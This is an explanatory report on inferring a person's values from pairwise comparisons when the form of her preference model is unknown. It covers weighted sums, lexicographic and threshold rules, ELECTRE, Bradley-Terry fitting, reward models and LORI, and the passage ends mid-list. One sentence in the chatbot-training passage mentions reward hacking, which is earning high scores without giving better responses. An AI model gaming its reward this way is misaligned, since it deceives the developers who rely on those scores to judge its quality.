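# Inferring a person's values from stated preferences when the form of their preference model is unknown

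## The question and the terms it needs

A stated preference is a person's report that one option is better than another, or at least as good. Firms that build recommender systems, analysts who advise governments and researchers who train AI systems all collect such reports, since people often find it easier to choose between two things than to write down what they value. But the reports are few compared with the number of options. Wilson, George and O'Sullivan (2015), in *Computation and Complexity of Preference Inference Based on Hierarchical Models*, point out that people have limited patience for questions, so a system that relies on their answers tends to have a very incomplete picture of their preferences. To infer a person's preferences between pairs she hasn't judged, the system's designers have to assume something about how she compares options in general.

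Many assumptions are possible. She might add up each option's merits, giving some more weight than others. She might care about one thing first and use the rest only to break ties. Or she might want an option to meet some minimum and not care by how much it exceeds it. A handful of answers will often fit all three assumptions, even though the assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions about the next pair.

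### Options, criteria and models

An option is anything the person may have to compare, such as a car, a patient waiting for a kidney, a policy, or an AI system's answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it belongs to somebody, and comparative because it ranks one thing against another, whereas "good" applies to one thing at a time. A strict preference means "better than", while a weak preference means "at least as good as", which allows a tie.

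A strict preference can support more inferences than a weak one because it rules out more of the ways a person might be comparing the options. Wilson and his co-authors give an example with three options and three criteria. The person's weak preference for the first option over the second leaves open how the second compares with the third, but a strict preference would imply that the third is also better than the second.

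A criterion is one respect in which options are scored, such as safety or savings. Philosophers draw a related distinction between partial and total preferences. Someone choosing a building design may rank the designs one way by cost and another by fire safety or looks, and these rankings are her partial preferences. She may also have a ranking all things considered, which is her total preference and usually the one an adviser wants.

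If one option is at least as good as another on every criterion and better on at least one, it dominates the other and can be recommended without a model of the person's preferences. Corrente, Greco and Zappalà (2024), in *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression*, call dominance the only objective information in the scores, but rather poor information, because most options are better than others on some criteria and worse on others. Comparing options when neither dominates requires some way of combining the criteria. They list three: computing an overall value for each option, comparing options in pairs without computing overall values, and applying if-then rules that an analyst extracts from the person's past decisions.

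A preference model is a fully specified rule of this kind. Given any two options, it determines which is better for the person (or, in some versions, how likely she is to choose each). For example, "twice the safety score plus the savings score" is a preference model. A model's form is its general shape before anyone fills in the numbers, which here is "some number times safety plus some other number times savings."

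A family of models is the set of preference models that a method treats as possible. It may include one form, with every permissible choice of numbers, or several forms. The consistent models are those in the family that agree with everything the person has stated.

The designers have to choose a family of preference models, usually before the person has answered any questions. A very permissive family supports few conclusions. If the designers assume only that the person can rank all the options, with ties allowed, they can infer from "A is better than B" and "B is better than C" that A is better than C, but they can infer little beyond such chains. If they assume a weighted sum, or a strict order of importance among the criteria, they can draw many more conclusions from the same answers, but they will also make more mistakes if the assumption is wrong.

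### One answer about two cars

Suppose an assistant is helping a person choose a car. Every car has scores from 0 to 10 for safety and savings, in that order, and higher is better on both. So far the person has said only that car A, with scores (6,4), is better than car B, with scores (4,6). Each car beats the other on one score, so her answer carries information about how she compares cars. At least three explanations fit her answer.

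1. She uses a weighted sum, with more weight on safety than on savings. A is two points ahead on safety and two points behind on savings, so any such weights put A in front.
2. She puts safety first and looks at savings only in a tie. A is safer, and that is the end of it.
3. She has a safety threshold, *t*. Any car with a safety score of at least *t* beats any car below *t*, and between two cars on the same side of the threshold the one with more savings wins. Since A has less savings than B, A can only have won because the threshold separates the two cars. So *t* lies above 4 and is at most 6.

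The assistant now has to judge three new pairs:

- E = (8,5) or F = (3,6)
- G = (10,5) or H = (6,6)
- C = (7,2) or D = (6,9)

Dominance doesn't help with any of them. G has four more points of safety than H and one point less of savings, so G is better under both a weighted sum that favours safety and the safety-first rule. Under the threshold rule, H is better. The threshold is at most 6, so both cars reach it, G's extra safety doesn't count, and the car with more savings is better.

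The person has said nothing that favours one of these explanations over the others. An assistant that recommends G therefore relies on its designers' guess about the form of her preference model, which they may not have noticed making.

### Numbers, form and errors

The assistant's ignorance has three parts, and it helps to keep them apart because different remedies work on each.

The first is ignorance of the numbers. Even if the designers knew that the person uses a weighted sum, they would know only that safety has more than half of the total weight. With 51 percent on safety, A beats B by 5.02 to 4.98, and a point of safety is worth barely more than a point of savings. With 90 percent on safety, A wins by 5.8 to 4.2, and a point of safety is worth nine points of savings. These two weightings could favor different cars in other choices. The threshold is also uncertain, though less so,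 since both 4.5 and 6 fit her answer. More questions usually shrink this uncertainty, but a finite number of answers rarely narrows it to a single set of numbers.

A well-chosen question can also help identify the form of the preference model (asking about G and H would be a good start), but only if the designers have thought of the right alternatives. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) discusses people who had to decide which of two patients should get a kidney. Some considered only whether a patient had any dependents, not how many. A model that multiplies the number of dependents by a weight cannot represent that rule, whatever the weight.

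A person's choices often don't reveal the form of their preference model. In *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions*, Atun, de Gardelle and Usher (2026) simulated people who pick a single criterion at random, with more important criteria picked more often, and choose the option that scores higher on it. The decision weights estimated from these choices showed the same pattern as those for simulated people who weigh every criterion. In a second version, the simulated people skip a criterion if the two options differ too little on it. The researchers tested these choices with a procedure for distinguishing weighted averaging from a rule that considers the most important criterion first, and between 74 and 85 percent of the results favoured weighted averaging. They needed response times to tell the strategies apart, and most systems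 that learn from stated preferences do not use response times.

Designers also cannot look up which form people use. Evidence from the laboratory experiment that followed those simulations favoured weighted averaging, but the experimenters had told participants how much each criterion should count. In *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice*, Banavar and Bansak (2026) let participants decide this for themselves and asked them to make thirty choices in each of three areas: immigrants to admit, Senate primary candidates and climate policies. In the version of the experiment where the two profiles always differed on every attribute, their method classified 53.7 percent of people as going by the most important attribute and 29.8 percent as using a weighted sum. Two thirds of these participants were not classified the same way in all three areas. So a correct finding about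 how someone chooses candidates may not apply to how she chooses climate policies or cars.

The third uncertainty is whether the person's answers are accurate. She may have misread the scores or clicked the wrong button. If her one answer about A and B was a mistake, all three explanations lose their only support. AI researchers usually assume that people mostly choose the better option and that their errors are random. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe the most common version of this assumption, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(*βU*). Here *U* is the expected value of the choice to the person and *β* measures her reliability. At *β* = 0 she chooses at random, and as *β* grows without limit she approaches always choosing the best option. They object that real errors are often systematic rather than random,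 because people rely on shortcuts and react to how a question is framed.

An assistant that assumes the wrong form for a person's preference model can also mistake her consistent answers for errors. Suppose the person then chooses H over G. No weighted sum fits both that answer and her earlier one, so an assistant built around weighted sums must treat one of them as a mistake, even though both fit the threshold rule.

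Requiring people to answer can also produce bad answers. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) consider somebody who must choose whether a runaway trolley spares her mother or a thousand other people. She holds both priorities firmly and may have no settled way to trade them off. If the questionnaire forces a choice, she may respond arbitrarily, and the learner then treats her response as evidence about her values. Some philosophers go further and hold that people construct their overall preferences when asked for them. To the extent that they are right, the person has no single, finished preference model for the assistant to discover.

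The three uncertainties can be studied together. Banavar and Bansak's method uses a single person's choices to estimate which strategy she follows (form), how much weight she puts on each attribute (numbers), and how faithfully she carries the strategy out (errors).

### One model or all of them

Several research communities have worked on this problem, mostly using their own terms. Decision analysis is a branch of operations research that helps people choose when criteria conflict. *Fifty years of multiple criteria decision analysis* (Greco, Słowiński and Wallenius, 2025) describes the field's main challenge as combining those criteria into a preference model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025), logicians' work on the formal principles that govern "better than" goes back to Sören Halldén in 1957 and Georg Henrik von Wright in 1963, and computer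 scientists have since developed compact notations for preferences that hold other things being equal. Psychologists study which rules people actually follow. AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values, is the newest of these fields, and it commonly uses comparisons between pairs of options as data.

In alignment, the usual next step is to fit one model. Flanigan and Si describe collecting many comparisons, then finding the choice model that reproduces them as faithfully as possible. This is often a Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of choosing an option rises smoothly with its lead in total score. Decision analysts began in a similar way. Their 1982 method, ordinal regression, turns a few comparisons into a preference model, very often a single function that gives every option a value. Fitting one model is attractive because it can be used to compare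 every pair of options, including G and H, and give the person a recommendation.

The alternative is to keep every consistent model and accept only the conclusions they all share. Wilson and his colleagues call this preference inference. They infer that one option is preferred to another only if every model in the family that satisfies the stated preferences also satisfies the inferred one. Decision analysts arrived at much the same idea in 2008 and called it robust ordinal regression. They call a preference necessary if it holds in all consistent models and possible if it holds in at least one. *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps (2015)* calls relying on necessary preferences a conservative approach, which seems fair.

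Preference inference is more or less conservative depending on the family of models it considers. If the family contains only weighted sums, every consistent model ranks G above H, so preference inference yields G. If the family also contains threshold rules, the consistent models disagree, so it infers no preference between G and H. The second result better reflects how little the person has said, but it is less useful to someone deciding what to buy. The inferred preferences are guaranteed to match hers only if her actual rule is in the family and her answers were correct.

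A designer can choose one preference model and risk being wrong about its form, or draw only the conclusions shared by every model consistent with the person's stated preferences, which often leaves nothing to recommend. Weighting the models by probability is a middle course. The question is when agreement among all the consistent models gives safer conclusions than one learned model, and how much useful advice the person loses as a result.

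## The rules by which a person may compare options

The car buyer's one answer fits three rules, and psychologists and decision analysts have described many more. The rules differ mainly in how much information about the options a person uses, and in whether a good score on one criterion can make up for a bad score on another. In the formulas below, *a* and *b* are options, *a*ᵢ is the score of *a* on criterion *i*, there are *n* criteria, and higher scores are better.

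### Adding up the scores

A person who uses a weighted sum gives each option the value

*U*(*a*) = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

and the option with the higher value is better. With a weight of 2 on safety and 1 on savings, a point of safety is worth two points of savings at every level. The step from 1 to 2 on safety counts exactly as much as the step from 9 to 10, which is hard to believe of most car buyers.

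An additive value function drops that assumption:

*U*(*a*) = *v*₁(*a*₁) + *v*₂(*a*₂) + … + *v*ₙ(*a*ₙ)

Each function *v*ᵢ converts a score into a value. The value must never fall as the score rises, but otherwise the function can have any shape. For instance, if safety above 7 adds nothing for this buyer, *v*₁ is flat from 7 upward, and the cars (7,5) and (10,5) tie. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (Da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026), a review of ways to measure national wellbeing, notes that analysts often use the logarithm of income because an extra unit of income matters more to a poor person.

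### Taking the criteria in order

A person who follows a lexicographic rule compares options the way a dictionary orders words. *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2007) defines *a* as better than *b* under this rule if *a*ₖ > *b*ₖ for some criterion *k* and the two options have equal scores on every criterion more important than *k*. A buyer who puts safety first therefore prefers car C (7,2) to car D (6,9), regardless of D's seven extra points of savings.

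Wilson and colleagues allow several criteria to be equally important. The person combines the scores within the most important group, for example by adding them, and looks at the next group only if the totals are equal. If safety and savings form the top group and comfort comes next, cars A (6,4) and B (4,6) tie at 10 points, so she prefers the more comfortable one. She may also leave some criteria out of the order.

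Kohli and Jedidi add two variants. In the satisficing variant, a person treats some levels of a criterion as equally good, such as any amount of computer memory above a certain point. In the binary variant, she ranks the individual levels by importance instead of ranking whole criteria. One consumer in their data put Dell computers ahead of all others, then looked at price, and then preferred Compaq to an unbranded machine. Brand and price can't be ranked as whole criteria for this consumer, because one brand distinction came before price and another came after it.

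### Setting minimum levels

The simplest threshold rule sets a minimum *t*ᵢ for each criterion and accepts option *a* if *a*ᵢ ≥ *t*ᵢ on every criterion. If a car needs at least 5 for safety and 3 for savings, A is acceptable and B isn't. The rule doesn't determine which acceptable car is best.

A person may also judge an option good if it reaches the minimum level on a sufficient set of criteria, a rule that Ersek Uyanık (2023) studies in the doctoral thesis *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model*. Any set that contains a sufficient set is also sufficient, but otherwise the person can decide freely which sets are sufficient. This allows 168 possible rules for four criteria and 2,414,682,040,998 for seven, not counting the choice of minimum levels.

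Analysts usually reduce this number by giving each criterion a weight and calling a set sufficient if its weights add up to at least some majority threshold *λ*. Some rules can't be expressed this way. Suppose criteria 1 and 2 together are enough, and so are 3 and 4, but 1 and 3 are not enough, and neither are 2 and 4. The first two facts require the four weights to add up to at least 2*λ*, while the last two require them to add up to less than 2*λ*, so no weights can represent this rule.

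In elimination by aspects, a rule the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1972, a person applies one requirement at a time. *Elimination by aspects* gives the example of a traveller who rules out every hotel with fewer than three stars, then narrows the list by distance from the beach, then by guest reviews, until one hotel is left. In Tversky's theory, the person picks each requirement at random, with more important ones more likely to come up, so the same person may choose differently on different days.

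Frank Restle had described a similar search between two options in 1962. The person picks an aspect and chooses the option that has it if the other doesn't; if both or neither have it, she picks another aspect. The lecture slides *Heuristic Choice Models* give the resulting probability of choosing *a* over *b* as

*v*(aspects only *a* has) / [*v*(aspects only *a* has) + *v*(aspects only *b* has)]

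where *v* is the total importance of those aspects. If the aspects peculiar to *a* have importance 3 and those peculiar to *b* have importance 1, she chooses *a* three times out of four. Aspects that the two options share make no difference.

### Counting the criteria for and against

A person who tallies counts the criteria on which each option is better and chooses the option with the higher count. Cars A and B are each better on one criterion, so tallying gives a tie. The buyer said that A was better, so she can't have been just tallying these two criteria.

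ELECTRE, a family of methods that the French analyst Bernard Roy began to develop in the 1960s, gives the criteria unequal votes and adds a veto. In a simple version, the weights add up to 1, and *a* outranks *b* if two conditions hold:

- the weights of the criteria on which *a*ᵢ ≥ *b*ᵢ add up to at least the majority threshold *λ*;
- on every criterion, *b*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ is smaller than the veto threshold for that criterion.

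*A theoretical look at ELECTRE TRI-nB and related sorting models* (2020) states the principle that *a* must be at least as good as the other option on a sufficiently important set of criteria and unacceptably worse on none. More elaborate versions give partial credit for a near miss. If a shortfall of up to one point counts as no shortfall and a shortfall of three points earns nothing, a shortfall of two points earns half the criterion's weight. The number of settings grows quickly. ELECTRE TRI, the version for sorting options into categories, needs 31 numbers for five criteria and three categories, by Ersek Uyanık's count.

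Tallying and outranking don't always produce a ranking. Take three cars scored on safety, savings and comfort:

- J = (8,6,4)
- K = (6,4,8)
- L = (4,8,6)

Car J is better than car K on safety and savings, K is better than car L on safety and comfort, and L is better than J on savings and comfort. Someone who tallies therefore prefers J to K, K to L, and L to J, and ELECTRE with equal weights and a two-thirds majority produces the same cycle. If a shortfall of four points triggers a veto, no car outranks any other, because the winner of each comparison is four points behind on the remaining criterion. In ELECTRE TRI, analysts avoid this difficulty by comparing each option with fixed profiles at the boundaries between categories instead of with the other options.

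### When one criterion changes how another counts

Sometimes the importance of a criterion depends on the option's other features. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed people about who should get a donated kidney. Two participants said that a patient's child dependents matter only if the children are young or the patient is young, with the patient's age serving as a proxy for the children's ages.

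Cousins and colleagues represent such a person as working in two stages. She first edits each criterion, for instance by ignoring it or reducing it to yes or no, and then combines the edited scores. The editing of one criterion may depend on the scores on others. If she combines them by adding, the value of an option is

*U*(*a*) = *h*₁(*a*₁; *c*) + *h*₂(*a*₂; *c*) + … + *h*ₙ(*a*ₙ; *c*)

where *c* stands for the scores that set the context. For the two people in the interviews, the patient's age would belong to *c*, and the function for dependents would be zero for an old patient.

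### Which losses a person can make up

Da Silva Vieira and colleagues call a rule fully compensatory if gains on one criterion offset losses on another at a constant rate, and partially compensatory if the rate depends on the criteria's levels. The geometric mean, which the UN uses in its Human Development Index, is partially compensatory. When two equally weighted criteria both score 5, an equal gain on one offsets a small loss on the other. When they score 2 and 8, offsetting a small loss on the lower one takes a gain four times as large on the higher one.

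The forms differ a good deal in what can make up for a lower safety score:

| Form | What makes up for a lower safety score |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A fixed number of savings points for each point of safety |
| Additive value function | Savings, at a rate that depends on both scores; nothing, if safety has a large enough step |
| Lexicographic rule, safety first | Nothing |
| The car buyer's threshold rule | Nothing, if the car drops below the threshold; otherwise there is no loss to make up |
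| Tallying | A win on another criterion, however narrow |
| ELECTRE | Wins on criteria with enough weight, unless the shortfall reaches the veto |

The word "non-compensatory" can mislead, because a non-compensatory rule may still let several small wins make up for a large loss. Under a strict definition from the economist Peter Fishburn, a preference is non-compensatory if it depends only on which criteria each option wins, not by how much. Tallying meets that definition, yet it lets two wins by one point outweigh a loss by nine. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues make the same point about countries, since one that does terribly on a single indicator can still win most of its pairwise comparisons. Protecting a minimum level of safety requires a threshold, a veto, or a rule that compares options on safety first.

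### How the forms nest

A weighted sum is an additive value function whose curves are all straight lines. The geometric mean multiplies the scores, but it is also an additive value function, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing the order of the options.

It's less obvious that a lexicographic rule can be a weighted sum. Kohli and Jedidi prove that the two give the same ranking exactly when, for every criterion *k*,

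*w*ₖ × (smallest step on *k*) > the sum of *w*ⱼ × (full range of *j*) over all less important criteria *j*

Weighted scoring ranks options the same way as a strict order of priorities if the smallest possible gain on each criterion outweighs the largest possible loss on all the criteria below it combined. If cars are scored in whole numbers from 0 to 10 on safety and savings, the smallest gain is 1 and the largest loss is 10, so the weight on safety must be more than ten times the weight on savings. A buyer who puts more than 10/11 (about 91 percent) of the total weight on safety therefore ranks all such cars exactly as a buyer who compares safety first and uses savings only to break ties. For three criteria, weights of 121, 11 and 1 are enough. For ten, the first weight must be more than two billion times the last.

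These weights work only for the scores they were built for. If a reviewer starts awarding half points, one car might score (6.5,0) and another (6,10). Weights of 11 and 1 give totals of 71.5 and 76, so the less safe car wins. The designers could raise the first weight above 20, but if scores can be any real number, the differences between them can be arbitrarily small and no weight is large enough. A result going back to the economist Gérard Debreu in 1954 shows that no value function of any kind reproduces the lexicographic order in that case. The problem doesn't arise for a finite list of cars, so a designer who allows every weighted sum has already allowed every lexicographic rule for that list.

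The same construction works for Wilson and colleagues' groups of criteria when the person adds scores within a group. Criteria in the same group get equal weights, and the weights drop steeply from one group to the next.

The car buyer's threshold rule is an additive value function with a step, though not a weighted sum. Let *v*₁ be 0 below the threshold and 11 from the threshold upward, and let *v*₂ be the savings score. The step has to be larger than 10 so that no difference in savings can cancel it. With a threshold of 5, car A is worth 15 and car B 6, which agrees with the buyer's answer, and H beats G by 17 to 16. In Kohli and Jedidi's terms, this is a satisficing lexicographic rule, since she puts safety first but recognises only two levels of it.

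Tallying matches an equally weighted sum if every criterion is yes-or-no. With finer scores, it can produce the cycle among J, K and L. No value function can do that, because it would have to give each option a higher number than the next, all the way around the cycle.

Additive value functions can't represent interactions either. Suppose someone thinks dependents matter only when the patient is young. If two young patients are otherwise alike, she gives the kidney to the one with two children rather than the one with none. An additive value function can match this choice only by giving two children a higher value than none, but then it also favors the patient with two children when both patients are old, a case she considers a tie. A lexicographic rule fails for the same reason, since it compares the number of dependents whenever the ages are equal. So even a family that includes every additive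 value function leaves out some ordinary ways of thinking.

### Which rules people use

Kohli and Jedidi asked 69 MBA students at a US East Coast university to rate 16 hypothetical laptops from 1 to 100. The laptops differed in price, memory, brand, processor speed and hard drive. The researchers turned each student's ratings into pairwise comparisons and fitted five models to them: the standard lexicographic rule, its satisficing and binary variants, a combination of both variants, and what they call a linear model. The linear model gives every level of every attribute its own value, so it is what this report calls an additive value function.

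The researchers assigned some lexicographic rule to 46 of the 69 students and the linear model to the other 23. Of the 46, 14 got the standard rule, 28 the satisficing variant, three the binary variant and one the combination. Among the 28 satisficers, 61 percent treated 64 and 96 megabytes of memory as equally good, and 79 percent treated Dell and Compaq as equally good. Had the researchers tested only the standard rule, they would have concluded that few people choose lexicographically.

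The two-thirds figure depends on how the researchers broke ties. Every lexicographic rule in the study is a special case of the linear model, so it can never fit better. The researchers assigned a lexicographic rule whenever the linear model's advantage was not statistically significant, and with only 16 laptops per student, a modest advantage could easily go undetected. But the lexicographic rules predicted about as well as the linear model for those 46 students. When the researchers held out one laptop at a time and predicted how it would compare with the others, both got roughly 89 percent of the pairs right. A lexicographic rule therefore describes these students' ratings well, but they may have been weighing every feature, with weights that fell steeply from one feature to the next.

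Kohli and Jedidi also tested a shortcut, which was to fit a regression to the ratings and infer the attributes' order of importance from their estimated effects. For the 28 satisficers, this order reproduced the ratings much less well than the lexicographic rule fitted directly, with an average rank correlation of 0.65 compared with 0.88.

Interviews can show things that ratings can't. In 2024, Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public, asking each to make three choices between two kidney patients and explain their reasons. Ten used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before weighing it. Three considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, and one of them explained that the suffering is enormous whether one child or two may lose a parent. Four gave the patients points. One of these counted three points for one patient and two for the other,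 then said that dependents and years of life weighed more, which is somewhere between tallying and a weighted sum. Eight decided at least one hard case on a single prominent feature, often after discarding others.

Several participants ignored small differences. One put years of life first and looked at dependents only if the years were close. This relaxed version of the lexicographic rule can produce circular preferences. Suppose "close" means a gap of less than five years. Patient A would gain 10 years and has two dependents, patient B would gain 13 and has one, and patient C would gain 16 and has none. A beats B and B beats C on dependents, but C beats A on years of life.

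Twenty interviews are too few to show how common any of these rules is, and people don't always know how they decide. When the interviewers showed participants five descriptions of decision strategies, many chose "assign weights and add them up" as the closest to their own, including some who had just reasoned in other ways. None of them could give precise weights. Some also confused how they had chosen with the policy they would recommend. Still, the interviews are good evidence that thresholds and interactions occur in people's reasoning about serious choices, so a designer has little reason to exclude them in advance.

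### Whether people keep to the same rule

Everything so far assumes that the person has one rule and sticks to it. But four of the 20 people in the kidney interviews changed their minds as they talked. One had said that a patient's working hours shouldn't matter, then found themselves treating those hours as a sign of quality of life.

A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), followed people for up to two weeks. It analysed the answers of 404 participants who had each completed at least three sessions of 60 kidney comparisons. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. One of these, listed in the paper's extended version, sets an obese patient who has no dependents, does not drink and has no criminal record against a patient of normal weight who has three dependents, has one drink a day and has committed two serious crimes. On average, participants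 changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the comparison, and did so most often when it involved many trade-offs.

The researchers also fitted a separate weighted model to each participant's answers in each session, then checked how often two sessions' models agreed about 10,000 random pairs of patients. Agreement, corrected for chance, tended to fall as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Some people's models changed much more than others'. The 147 participants who were steadier than the median in both their answers and their models relied on fewer features over time. The 153 who were less steady in both kept using many features and changed how much weight they gave each one. Neural networks trained on each person's own choices had an average error rate 16 percentage points higher for the less steady group.

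A fitted model can change even when the person's values don't. Sixty answers are not many for estimating eight weights, so careless answers alone would make the estimates vary. The models were also weighted sums, so someone with a steady threshold rule could get different weights in each session because each session contained different random pairs. The researchers say that choices alone don't reveal why someone's preferences changed. For example, a participant who uses fewer features by the fifth session may have worked out what matters to her, or may just be tired.

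## Fitting a single model to a person's answers

Most systems that learn from comparisons fit a single preference model. Their designers choose the model's form, which determines how probable each answer is for any parameter values. They then use maximum likelihood, which means searching for the parameter values that make the person's actual answers most probable.

The method uses probabilities because people slip, and a model that allowed no errors would fall to a single misclick. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, as the predominant choice in machine learning. If *U*(*a*) is the total score of option *a*, the chance that the person chooses *a* over *b* is

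*P*(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*U*(*a*) − *U*(*b*))))

When the scores are equal, the chance is one half. A lead of one point raises it to 73 percent, two points to 88 percent and five points to 99 percent. Only the lead matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the chance.

To fit the model, the designers look for the parameter values that give the smallest total loss over the person's answers. The loss for each answer is −log *P*, where *P* is the probability the model gave to what the person actually chose. The loss is 0.31 if the model gave that choice a 73 percent chance, 1.31 if it gave 27 percent, and 4.6 if it gave 1 percent, so the search tends to avoid parameter values that make the model confidently wrong.

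### One answer, one set of weights

Suppose the car buyer's assistant fits a weighted sum, with a share *w* of the weight on safety and the rest on savings. Car A (6,4) then leads car B (4,6) by 4*w* − 2 points. Her answer that she prefers car A has a probability of 50 percent at *w* = 0.5 and 88 percent at *w* = 1, so maximum likelihood puts all the weight on safety, which is a lot to conclude from one answer. If the weights don't have to add up to 1, there is no best fit, because doubling any weights that favor car A makes her answer more probable.

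Designers get around this by asking more questions, by penalising extreme weights, or by treating the answers as error-free and picking any weights that agree with all of them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, use Bradley-Terry fitting in some experiments and the error-free method in others. Their system learns objectives for tasks such as setting pandemic lockdown rules. Language models propose the criteria, and the system learns the weights from comparisons. They assume a weighted sum because their method of selecting questions relies on it. That is a reasonable engineering choice, but it isn't evidence that people compare lockdown policies this way.

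For the car buyer, the midpoint of the safety weights consistent with her answer is 0.75. This is a sensible choice, and it predicts which option she would prefer in each of the three new pairs.

| Pair | Total scores | Fitted model's choice | Bradley-Terry chance | Safety-first rule | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E (8,5) or F (3,6) | 7.25 and 3.75 | E | 97% | E | E |
| G (10,5) or H (6,6) | 8.75 and 6.00 | G | 94% | G | H |
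| C (7,2) or D (6,9) | 5.75 and 6.75 | D | 73% | C | D |

The assistant computes only the middle columns. The last two show what the buyer would choose under other rules that fit her answer, which can't be seen from the fitted model. G looks almost as secure as E, but only E is the buyer's choice under all three forms.

The 94 percent is the chance that a person with exactly these weights picks G, allowing for slips. It isn't the chance that this buyer has these weights, or any weights. The 73 percent for D has the same limitation. D is the best option when the weight on safety is below 0.875, and C is the best above that, so the maximum-likelihood fit, which puts all the weight on safety, would have recommended C.

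### Reward models for language models

Companies that train language models use the same formula with a much more flexible score. A person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the technique, describes how developers use these comparisons to train a reward model. They take a language model and attach a small layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and response into a single number, which serves as *U*. They then adjust the network to reduce the average −log *P* over all the comparisons, usually going through the data only once so that the network doesn't memorise it. They use the reward model's scores as the reward when they train another language model.

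The developers don't specify criteria or weights. A large enough network can learn steps, curves and interactions, so its form is far less restrictive than a weighted sum. But the developers do assume that each response has a single score and that the chance of choosing one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores. This rules out a cycle like the one among cars J, K and L.

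*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes how developers improved a chatbot already in use, offers a way to relax this assumption. The developers trained one reward model to score each response separately and another to compare two responses and pick the better one, which doesn't require a single score for each. They trained the chatbot using only the first model's scores but measured its progress with both models, partly to guard against reward hacking, in which a system earns high scores without giving better responses.

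Even a flexible network learns only from which response won. As *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out, the training data don't record which qualities decided a comparison or how much each one counted. The network has to infer this from patterns across similar comparisons, and it may learn surface features instead.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) questions whether developers need Bradley-Terry at all. A reward model only has to rank responses correctly to choose the best one, so the exact probabilities don't matter. The paper therefore proposes using ordinary yes-or-no classifiers instead and compares the approaches in more than 12,000 experimental setups. The classifiers don't need the Bradley-Terry curve, but they still assume that a true score exists.

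Pukdee and his co-authors work out when that assumption holds and what the fit produces when it doesn't. Under a Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply. If a person picks *a* over *b* at odds of 3 to 1 and *b* over *c* at 2 to 1, she must pick *a* over *c* at 6 to 1. If her choices don't follow this pattern, fitting produces the Bradley-Terry model whose probabilities are closest to hers on average, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The result then depends partly on which questions she was asked.

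### Fitting an order of priorities

Maximum likelihood doesn't require a single score. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, fitted several scores in order of priority, with a method they call LORI. The person looks at the second score only if the options don't differ significantly on the first. The chance that *a* is significantly better than *b* on score *i* is

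1 / (1 + exp(−*α*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ(*a*) − *r*ᵢ(*b*) − *ε*ᵢ)))

where *r*ᵢ is the score, *α*ᵢ measures how consistent the person is and *ε*ᵢ is the smallest lead that she treats as significant. With one score and *ε* = 0, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again.

A buyer who puts safety first, with *α* = 1 and *ε* = 2 for both criteria, is choosing between C (7,2) and D (6,9). C is one point safer. She has a 27 percent chance of finding C significantly safer and a 5 percent chance of finding D significantly safer. In the other 68 percent of cases, she compares the savings and almost always picks D, which leads by seven points. Overall, she chooses D about 73 percent of the time, although a strict safety-first buyer would always choose C.

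LORI learns the scores as well as their order, and each score can mix several criteria. To test it, the researchers simulated doctors who compare courses of cancer treatment. The doctors first want the patient's average white blood cell count to reach 5, and once it does, they want the tumour to be small. After learning from 1,000 comparisons, LORI predicted 92.4 percent of new ones correctly, while a similar method with a single score predicted 89.1 percent.

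The researchers then trained a treatment policy with each learned model, and the gap widened. By the simulated doctors' own standard, the best possible policy produced the preferred course of treatment 82 percent of the time against the single-score policy, but only 62 percent of the time against LORI's. The 62 percent figure is uncertain by 16 points either way, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Even so, the three-point difference in accuracy was a poor guide to how good the resulting treatments were.

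Their other example uses about 2.45 million comparisons that they derived from US liver allocations in 2019. These are records of what the transplant system did, not stated preferences. The researchers described each match of a patient to a liver by benefit (the extra days the patient would probably live with the organ) and need (how soon the patient would probably die without it). The single-score fit was

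0.0086 × benefit + 0.0137 × need

so about 1.6 extra days of benefit make up for one day of need, however large the gap. LORI's first score was almost entirely need and its second almost entirely benefit. Under that fit, practically no benefit makes up for a gap in need of more than 65 days.

The same records thus gave two different accounts of how the system treats its sickest patients. Hüyük and his co-authors favour the lexicographic one because it matches the actual procedure. The US system offers a liver according to how sick patients are, and doctors may then decline it to wait for one that would benefit their patient more. Someone who had only the comparisons would have had less reason to prefer one account over the other.

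### Learning a curve for each criterion

Cousins and colleagues fit a broader form, the two-stage model in which a person first edits each feature and then combines the results. They derive it from five axioms about the chance that a person chooses one option over another:

- **Complementarity.** The order in which the options appear doesn't affect the choice. On its own this adds very little. Given a list of options, one can still assign numbers so that the difference between any two encodes the person's answer, even if her preferences run in a circle.
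- **Weak transitivity.** The chance of choosing *a* over *c* follows from the chances for *a* over *b* and *b* over *c*. This ties separate comparisons together.
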